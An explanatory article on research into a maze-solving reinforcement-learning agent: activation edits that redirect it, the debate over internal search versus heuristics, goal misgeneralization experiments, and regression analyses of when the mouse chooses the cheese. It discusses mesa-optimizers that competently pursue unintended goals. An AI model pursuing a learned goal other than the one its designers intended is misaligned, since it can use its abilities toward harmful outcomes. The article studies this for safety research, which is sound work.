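# Redirecting maze-solving neural networks by editing their activations

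## What is the maze agent, and what is in dispute about it?

The maze agent is a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through computer-generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) overwrote one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of the network's computation, without retraining it. The mouse often headed instead for the part of the maze that matched the position of the edited number.

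*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that preceded the paper of the same title, reported that editing the activations redirects the agent reliably to targets in the upper right of the maze and less reliably to targets elsewhere. People disagree about how to explain the redirection. The network may contain a route-finding procedure that anyone can point at a new destination, or training may have given it a cruder rule that happens to take a location as one of its inputs.

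### The maze

The game comes from the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 simple video games that researchers at OpenAI built to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never met. A program generates each level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the maze generator as using Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with walls around every cell, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. A maze made this way has no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares, which is convenient for research because researchers can refer to "the route" to a square without ambiguity.

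Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the smaller ones are padded to fill a 25×25 grid. The mouse starts in the bottom left and has five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward. Training slightly favors shorter routes because it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 50 steps away counts for about 9.5 instead of 10.

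At every step, the network receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze from above. Each maze square is only about two and a half pixels wide, so the cheese appears as a small yellow smudge, but the image still contains all the information needed to work out the route.

### The network and its training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for an earlier project, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studied agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

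The maze agent is a policy network, which takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The rule that maps observations to these probabilities is called the policy. In a corridor that runs upward, the network might give "up" a probability of 0.9 and split the rest among the other four actions. The game then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The network actually has fifteen outputs, because Langosco and colleagues used one design for all their games and some games need more buttons. In the maze, three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and seven do nothing. The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs.

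The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed. Activations are numbers that the network computes anew for each image it processes.

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and computes a number at each position. For example, a filter one pixel wide might add a pixel's red and green values and subtract twice its blue value. It would give 2 on a yellow pixel (red 1, green 1, blue 0) and 0 on a white or black one. Applied to an image of a black and white maze with yellow cheese, it would produce a grid of zeros with a small patch of 2s where the cheese is. That grid is a channel, and each number in it is an activation. If one of the zeros is changed to a 2, the later layers receive much the same signal as they would from a small piece of cheese at that position, although the image has none there. Real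 filters are wider and mostly operate on the output of other filters, so many channels have no such simple interpretation.

The 15 layers follow a design called IMPALA, in three blocks of five. Each block starts with one convolution and a step that halves the grid's width and height, so the grid shrinks from 64×64 to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. Two residual blocks follow, with two convolutions each. A residual block computes a correction to its input and adds it on. For example, an activation of 2.0 becomes 1.5 if the correction is −0.5, and stays at 2.0 if the correction is 0. Information about the cheese can therefore pass through many layers without each one having to recompute it.

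Mini and colleagues made their edits about halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. That layer has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Each activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so an edit targets a small area rather than an exact square.

The network has no memory. It gets a new image each time the mouse takes a step, with no record of which corridors it has already tried. If it plans at all, it has to do all the planning in one pass through the layers and repeat it at the next step. Turner and colleagues point out that, within that pass, each convolution carries information only one grid position, and the fully connected layers, in which every input can affect every output, come only at the end. This design seems poorly suited to tracing a long, winding corridor, but it doesn't rule that out,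 since the grid gets coarser on the way and one position in the last block spans about three maze squares.

Langosco and colleagues trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. After the mouse plays a batch of mazes, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. The expectation comes from the critic, a second part of the network that shares the convolutional layers with the policy. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network probably did not just memorize its mazes, because Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents in these games overfit badly to small sets of levels, but that the gap in performance between training levels and new ones closes with at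 most about 10,000 training levels.

In the standard game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues instead put it in the top right of every training maze. According to Mini and colleagues, they trained 15 networks that differed in where the cheese could be. For the first it was always in the corner square, for the second it could be in any free square of the top-right 2×2 region, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. Except in the smallest mazes, this network was never rewarded for reaching the bottom right. When the researchers later put cheese in other places, the mouse sometimes got it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

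### Search or heuristic

Suppose the mouse is in the bottom-left corner and its target lies five squares to the right, behind a wall. The only route goes up, around the wall and back down.

A general search would find that route. It generates candidate plans, evaluates them against a target, and works for any target. In a maze, it could follow every corridor outward from the mouse, branch at each junction, drop the branches that end without reaching the target, and output the first move of the branch that reaches it. If the target were moved to the top left, the same procedure would find the new route.

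A goal-conditioned heuristic also takes the target as an input, but it outputs moves without comparing candidate plans. The crudest version always takes the opening that points most nearly at the target. This works well enough when the target is up and to the right and the corridors happen to run that way. If the target is behind a wall, the mouse never gets around it, and because it has no memory, it can't detect that it is stuck. Training can produce far better rules than this, with exceptions for many common wall patterns, and a good enough rule would solve nearly every maze.

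Editing the activations could redirect the mouse whether the network uses a search or a heuristic, so a successful redirection doesn't settle which one it uses. The mouse's performance with targets unlike those in training is better evidence. If the edit gets the target across to the whole network, a search should reach the bottom right about as well as the top right, whereas a heuristic learned from cheese in the top right need not. The patchy results elsewhere in the maze therefore suggest a heuristic, but only tentatively, because the edit may well not get the target across. Mini and colleagues found signs of further cheese-seeking circuits that their edits leave alone, so a failed redirection may just mean that the rest of the network didn't receive the new target.

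The training method doesn't settle the question either. The essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* draws much the same distinction between systems that work out an answer at run time, for instance by planning over actions, and systems that learn a mapping from inputs to answers and then apply it. PPO trains a network to go straight from observation to action, which puts the maze agent in the second group. But the network has to compute that mapping somehow, and PPO doesn't rule out doing so by search if searching gets the cheese.

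This possibility is why a mouse in a maze interests people who worry about AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. They call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and their concern is that its objective may differ from the one the programmers rewarded. Such a network could pursue the wrong objective in novel ways, much as human brains, which evolution produced, build computers and decide against having children. A network that relies on a bundle of heuristics can go wrong too, but it would be expected to lose its competence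 sooner in situations unlike training. Since the definition concerns what happens inside the network, watching the mouse can't establish whether the network is an optimizer. Langosco and colleagues accordingly wrote that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

The answer also bears on how far editing could go as a safety method. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to "just retarget the search" by finding the AI's internal search process and its internal concept of what its makers want, then making that concept the search's target. This would remove the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the makers would set the internal objective directly. But the plan requires the AI to have both an internal search process and a usable concept of what its makers want. Wentworth granted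 that either assumption could fail, and he didn't think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the first assumption in the comments. Shah argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, and that training strongly favors efficiency. A model might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work of finding a good plan would then happen in whatever process proposed them, and changing the target need not change that process. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search but is fast because of specialized knowledge about which positions win. That knowledge would be of little use if the goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible.

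Wentworth's reply uses mazes as its example. A* search, a standard pathfinding method, explores the most promising partial routes first, so it needs an estimate of the remaining distance. The straight-line distance, ignoring walls, provides one for any start and any goal. So a heuristic can be part of a general search. That seems right, and it makes the maze agent harder to classify, because a compass-like signal inside the network could be guiding a search or could be the whole policy.

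The dispute is harder to settle because people use the word "search" differently. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth described a process that takes in a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Read literally, this would include an enormous lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is stricter about the internal process, but *Selection vs Control* objects that it leaves out control processes such as thermostats, which steer towards a target without comparing alternatives. The compass rule is similar to a thermostat. *Searching for Search* concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is", let alone what it would look like in a trained network.

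Mini and colleagues did not claim to have found one. They described the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and suggested that policy networks may pursue several goals, each in different circumstances. In the comments on the blog post, one team member called retargeting the search impractical for AI of human-level generality, and said the work's appeal was learning what kind of motivational machinery training builds.

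## Why do game-playing agents learn goals their designers did not intend?

Goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal, is different from a loss of competence. Suppose a mouse has learned to reach cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, and someone moves the cheese to the top left. If the mouse has lost its competence, it wanders or gets stuck. If its goal has misgeneralized, it efficiently navigates unfamiliar corridors to the top-right corner, where there is no cheese. Neither mouse earns a reward, but an incompetent agent does harm only by accident. Langosco and colleagues point out that a competent one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

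The designers specified the mouse's reward correctly, since the mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. When designers specify a reward badly, the agent scores well without doing what they wanted, but a mouse that goes to the empty corner scores badly.

Langosco and colleagues formally distinguished the two failures by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first treats the path as an attempt to reach a goal, and averages the path's probability over all the goals the agent might have. The second treats the agent as a "device", a fixed table of reactions to whatever is directly in front of it, and averages over all such tables. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable, on average, under the goal explanation than under the device explanation.

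The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location were goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the actual games they relied on observing the agents' behavior.

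### Four games

In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set, the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

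Either a goal of moving right or a goal of reaching the end wall would explain the agent's behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, so its policy was goal-directed but very far from a general search.

In a single training run, the policy and the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, learned two different wrong goals. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent went through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. Even if the critic had learned the right goal, the policy might not have.

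The researchers kept the cheese in the top-right corner of each maze throughout training, then placed it at random afterward. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Always heading up and to the right would not have been enough to get there, because the mazes were new and their corridors often led away from the corner before leading back.

In both games, the agent could have learned to pursue either a fixed location or a visible object. A second version of the maze removed the location cue by rewarding the agent for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes had no yellow line, only a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. This was a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward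 was consistent with both goals.

The last game, keys and chests, is a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test reversed this ratio. The agent still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

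### More varied training levels

If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that just moves right loses no reward in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different percentage of levels for each. Randomizing 2% of levels was enough to cut the failures sharply, and higher percentages cut them further.

An agent that runs through the level will hit some coins by accident, so they compared these agents with a policy that could not see the coin. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed fewer coins than this baseline. It must have had some weak attraction to coins, so the summary "it learned to move right instead of getting the coin" is slightly too simple.

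Researchers widened the region in the top-right corner of the maze where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues found that networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or in the top-right 2×2 squares, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Networks trained on larger regions sometimes did, though even at 15×15 the mouse was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the corner, other distances being equal.

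The two experiments vary different things, which probably explains much of why 2% was enough in CoinRun when the maze needed such a large region. A randomly placed coin can appear anywhere, so even a few such levels give evidence against "move right" across the whole range of test levels, while a wider cheese region gives evidence only inside that region.

### Why the unintended goal is easier to learn

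Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training has to be varied enough to produce skills that survive a change of environment, because otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails when the environment changes. There also has to be a proxy, which is another goal that matches the reward in training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, and an agent trained on such a task may still learn the intended goal, so the conditions do little to predict when misgeneralization will occur.

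On their account, agents learn the proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is often easier to learn. It may depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests. The corner of a maze is always in the same direction from the start, while the cheese moves from maze to maze, so the corner is plausibly the easier goal to learn, although nobody has measured the difference directly.

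The colour and shape experiment shows that which goal is easier for an agent to learn can depend on details that no designer chose. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why the original agent went for the yellow gem. They first noticed that shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference by using pure colours and 5×5 mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

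They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the mazes it trains on. Most chose the yellow gem over a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many of these agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high red plus high green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid, and training never favors one over the other. In a maze with a black background, an agent that uses the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. It goes to the gem because that is the only object it can detect, and an observer concludes that it cares about colour more than shape. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may well pick the line.

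To test the channel explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents with black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, the agents that chose green over red should also be the ones that chose the yellow gem over the red line. They mostly were, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape after all.

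Another 512 agents were trained on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and some of them behaved like none of the earlier agents. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers acknowledge that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything deeper about shape. The results are also a reason for caution about the maze agent, because most of what is known about its internals comes from a single network, and one trained from another seed might have behaved differently.

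### Training on the levels that matter

If agents learn a proxy goal because too few training levels penalize it, one remedy is to find the levels that do and train on them more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when this should succeed.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because any mouse that takes the best route to the corner gets the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, except those where the mouse gets the cheese on its way to the corner.

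Rewards can be scaled so that the best possible total is at most 1. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds a perfect policy. If it only guarantees a result within ε of the best average, and α is no bigger than ε, then the training objective does not rule out the policy that always pursues the proxy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. In an environment where 90% of mazes are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss is more than 0.45.

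The result shows only that such a policy is possible, since it leaves out everything about which policies a network finds easy to learn.

The alternative is to minimize the worst-case *regret*, where regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. In the formal setting the policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. A policy that always goes to the corner fails this test if any available maze has its cheese somewhere else, however rare that maze is. Choosing training levels by regret works better than choosing the levels with the lowest scores, because an unsolvable level has a low score but no regret, and training on it teaches the policy nothing.

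The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that training achieves a low worst-case regret, which requires an adversary that can find the worst levels. It also assumes that those levels are available before deployment and that the reward is correct on them.

In practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated the adversary with two existing methods. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and alternates between training on them and sampling new levels that might be added to the store. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels, which can produce more high-regret levels. The researchers estimated regret as the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average return. For comparison, they also used an "oracle", a program that computes the true best return.

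The experiments tested the training methods on three grid games: a mouse with cheese usually in the corner, a mouse with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training, which samples levels at their natural frequency, produced agents that pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until that share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

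All the regret-based methods prevented the failure in the corner game when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle prevented it in all three games at every nonzero share tested. When there are no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods have none to amplify, but ACCEL can still prevent the failure if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

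Without the oracle, ACCEL had to rely on estimated regret, and in keys and chests it did worse than ordinary training. An agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high score in a level with few chests, so the best recorded score is too low. This makes the estimated regret too low, and the method skips the levels it needs. It seems that someone has to know roughly what good performance looks like on the unusual levels, which may be the main difficulty in more complicated tasks.

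### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents described so far each had one goal throughout training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when the goal changes partway. They trained 12 agents in 8×8 mazes, each to reach a different object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all.

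They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though training had not taught them how to choose between two objects and many of the objects were new to them. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

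Shape tended to matter more than colour in these agents, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Each object filled many more pixels than in the original mazes, where the line often vanished, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek still found the preference for yellow after fixing the images. The colours also differed. Given how the seed and the colour grids can affect preferences, a general rule such as "networks prefer colour" or "networks prefer shape" seems unlikely to hold.

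Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. Agents remained drawn to features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and their preference for the second goal's new feature increased much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would be expected to end up strongly drawn to crosses and hardly at all to black. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly.

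To explain this, Brown and Young built a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the whole network with a few numbers that stand for what attracts the agent, and a formula turns those numbers into the probability of reaching each object. The model then imitates training by adjusting the numbers, step by step, in whatever direction increases

p + τh(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the training goal, h(p) is the entropy of that outcome (highest when p is one half, zero when the outcome is certain), and τ sets how much entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the model would always push p towards 1. With it, the push stops at some level below 1, which represents an agent that is good but not perfect at its task.

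An old attraction can block a new one. If the pull towards crosses already brings p close to the stopping level, further training hardly strengthens the attraction to black. The fitted model predicted the agents' choices well, even after kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. The same reasoning might apply within a single stage of training. Once a mouse gets most of the available reward by heading for the corner, it can learn about cheese only from its remaining failures. But Brown and Young didn't test that case, and their objects had no fixed location.

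### Does the agent learn a goal that fits its training?

A common explanation is that several goals fit the training data equally well, and the agent happens to learn the wrong one. This explanation fits the maze network trained with cheese always in the corner square. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward, and the network learned to go to the corner.

"Go to the top-right corner" is a poor description of what the network that Mini and colleagues mainly studied had learned. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region, so a mouse that stopped at the corner would usually have earned nothing. "Go to the top-right region" is no better, because it doesn't specify what the mouse should do there. One member of the maze team has argued from this that training does not simply select goals that maximize reward and let the network's biases break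 ties, because then this network should have learned to always go to the cheese. When the cheese was outside the region and the route to it diverged from the route to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese only about 71% of the time. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

Allowing more complicated goals would rescue the summary. "Head up and to the right until the cheese is near, then go to the cheese" resembles what the mouse does and would have earned nearly all the available reward in training. The rule would sometimes lead to a wrong turn, because two squares that are close together can be far apart by corridor, but the discount is so slight that a detour barely reduces the reward. However, if any rule that did well enough in training counts as a "goal", the claim that the agent learned one is nearly empty.

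Another researcher replied that nobody holds the strong view that reward comes first and biases only break ties, because it implies that training should produce a network that has memorized the best moves for every training maze, and hardly anyone predicts that. This seems a fair description of what researchers would say if asked. Langosco and colleagues expected the ease of learning a proxy to matter as well as reward. But they also called it somewhat surprising that the mouse kept heading for the corner after the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was, so the simpler view probably had some influence on people's expectations.

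## What does the agent do when the cheese and the corner lie in different directions?

A few distances in the maze predict fairly well whether the mouse will get the cheese or continue to the top right. The mouse chooses at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. For example, the two paths might share their first 12 steps, then split at a square where the cheese is up a side corridor on the left and the corner is farther along on the right. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and we can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two attracts it.

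The mouse's choice can look erratic from maze to maze. In one example from Mini and colleagues' blog post, the mouse is three squares from the cheese but leaves for the corner. In a second maze, it takes a four-square detour to get the cheese. In a third, it doesn't take even a two-square detour, although the cheese is closer to it than in the second maze, both by corridor and in a straight line. The cheese in the second maze was nearer the top right.

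### Predicting whether the mouse gets the cheese

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the mouse once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where the cheese had been during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so always guessing "cheese" would predict the outcome with 71.4% accuracy.

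*Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Grietzer, 2023) considers 11 features of each maze. Ten are distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the top-right square, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The other is the cheese's position on the full grid. Six features, each used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese", and all six were distances from the cheese to another landmark. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not improve on that guess when used alone.

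The team combined features with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant to get a score z, and converts the score to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A statistical model using three distances, fitted on 80% of the runs, predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in the other 20% with 82.4% accuracy. It made more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese" would. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of the distances is longer.

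| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy using only this feature | Accuracy using the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The constant is 1.355. The published coefficients come without units, but they can't apply to raw counts of squares, because cheese 10 squares from the corner would then lower the score by 14 and the model would predict failure in nearly every maze. The numbers make sense if each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average, which is common practice. On that assumption, a maze that is average on every feature scores 1.355, which gives the mouse a 79% chance of getting the cheese.

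Now take a maze where the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, and half a standard deviation farther from the decision square by both measures:

z = 1.355 − 1.405 × 1 − 0.577 × 0.5 − 0.516 × 0.5 ≈ −0.60

This gives a probability of about 36%, so the model predicts that the mouse won't get the cheese. If the cheese were one standard deviation closer to the corner than average, with the other distances unchanged, the score would be 2.21 and the probability 90%. Mini and colleagues caution that the sizes of the coefficients are unreliable and put more weight on their signs, so these figures illustrate how the model works rather than how much each distance matters.

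The regression predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese, which can differ from what it chose at the fork. A mouse that ended up at neither the cheese nor the corner counts the same as one that went to the corner. The mouse's moves are also partly random, so a longer route to the cheese gives it more chances to go wrong. The number of steps might therefore predict failure even if it didn't influence the choice.

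Grietzer tested the effect of path distance by editing mazes by hand. The edits lengthened the corridor from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. Grietzer then measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese, which doesn't depend on what happens later. Longer corridors reliably lowered this probability. This is better evidence than the regression because only the corridor's length changed, and it makes the effect hard to doubt.

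### Does straight-line distance matter as well?

In their blog post, Mini and colleagues also emphasized the claim that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters even after accounting for the number of steps. This would be odd in an agent that only weighed rewards against the time needed to reach them, because it would treat cheese that is two squares away behind a wall, but 30 steps away by corridor, like any other cheese 30 steps away. A rule that responds to how close the cheese looks in the image would treat the cheese behind the wall differently.

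The evidence for this claim is weak. Leaving the feature out lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about 7 runs in a test set of about 1,050. Leaving out the number of steps instead lowers it by only 0.5 points. But leaving out both lowers it by 5.1 points, to 77.3%, because only the cheese's distance from the corner remains. The closeness of the cheese to the fork clearly matters, but either measure of it gives nearly the same accuracy as both together.

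One would expect this because the two features have a correlation of 0.886, which makes the uncertainty in each coefficient about twice what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Dan Braun, a reader, raised this problem in response to the blog post and warned that even the sign of such a coefficient can be misleading.

The team's main reply was that the signs of the regression coefficients are stable. They repeated a regression on all six individually useful features with 2,000 random splits of the data into training and test runs, and only the coefficients of the three features in the table never changed sign. They also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. According to Grietzer, the coefficients for both measures of the distance from fork to cheese kept their signs in those regressions too, while the coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner changed sign a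 few times. The later paper reports no sign changes for any of the three.

Sign stability partly answers the objection by showing that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual runs or one choice of features. But the 2,000 divisions all reuse the same runs, and any two training sets share about 80% of their runs, so the divisions provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent tests would. A fresh sample is a better test. When the team ran the mouse in another 10,000 mazes, most of the earlier results held up, but leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer called this surprising and the biggest source of doubt about the feature.

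The networks trained with other cheese regions add to the doubt. Mini and colleagues ran the three-feature regression on 13 networks, including the main one, with about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative coefficients in every network. The coefficient for straight-line distance from fork to cheese was zero in three networks, positive in one and barely negative in two more. It was most strongly negative in the network that the team had chosen to study. The zeros are weaker evidence against an effect than they seem, because the team used a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and tends to set the coefficient of one of two overlapping features to exactly zero, especially in small samples. Still, an effect this inconsistent across networks is not a good basis for a general claim about how such agents behave.

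The team became more cautious about the effect. Grietzer had "low confidence" in it, and Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result.

The team also gave up on another feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right corner. The blog post's regression used this and three other features, and it was right 83.3% of the time, against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese" in that sample. The distance feature had a positive coefficient, which implied that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, because a decision square far from the corner looks less like the situations in which the mouse got cheese in training. The coefficient was negative when they used this feature alone and became positive when they added the others. In the follow-up, Grietzer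 concluded that the effect was a statistical artifact.

That may be right, but a reader of the blog post suggested a reason for the positive sign. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to go to the cheese. This effect could easily be hidden when the feature is used alone, because forks far from the corner tend to occur in big mazes, where the cheese is often far away too. In that case, discarding every feature that changes sign would discard a real influence. Grietzer acknowledged that the procedure wasn't rigorous, and reported a statistician's advice that no rigorous method would be easy to apply here.

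### Several goals, or one set of habits?

The team chose these features because of shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope to explain how learning shapes what an agent wants. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those where the rewards came. In their example, a baby who tastes juice after reaching for it comes to reach for juice when it is around. On this view, the baby has many such influences rather than one overall objective that it consults everywhere, and its situation determines which ones are active and how strongly.

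According to the theory, the mouse has at least a cheese shard and a top-right shard. When moving towards cheese led to a reward in training, the cheese was usually close to the mouse and always close to the top right. The cheese shard should therefore be stronger the closer the cheese is to the mouse and the closer it is to the top right, and the mouse should go for the cheese when this shard outweighs the top-right one.

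The predictions from this reasoning had mixed results. Mini and colleagues say they predicted that straight-line distance from fork to cheese would have an effect, and that testing this was the only behavioral experiment Turner proposed before the project began. The effect appeared in the first sample and then mostly disappeared. The mouse's strong tendency to go to cheese near the top right fits the theory well. The team also expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was near the corner, but this did not hold in the four-feature regression. They reported these predictions together with the results, so outsiders can't check what they expected beforehand. They also admit that Turner tried editing the activations before writing down a prediction, though he had a hunch that it would move the mouse.

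In a questionnaire posted before the results, the team also asked readers to divide their probability between a single internal objective that the network plans towards, several goals that different contexts activate, and "something else weirder". Three respondents gave the single objective 10%, 10% and 0.5%. They disagreed about the rest, and one refused to put a number on the several-goals option because it depended on the definition. That seems a fair complaint, since it's hard to say what result would have supported "several goals" over "something weirder".

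One reader predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and that distance through the maze would not. The team found nearly the opposite. The same reader thought the mouse might go for cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that. Grietzer reported that the effect of distance was fairly smooth, without sudden jumps. But a logistic regression fits a smooth curve whatever the data look like, so it is a poor way to find a threshold.

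The results are evidence against an agent that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts each by the time needed to reach it. Such an agent's choice should not depend on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, yet removing that distance worsens the regression more than removing any other feature. This argument holds even if the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese has no effect.

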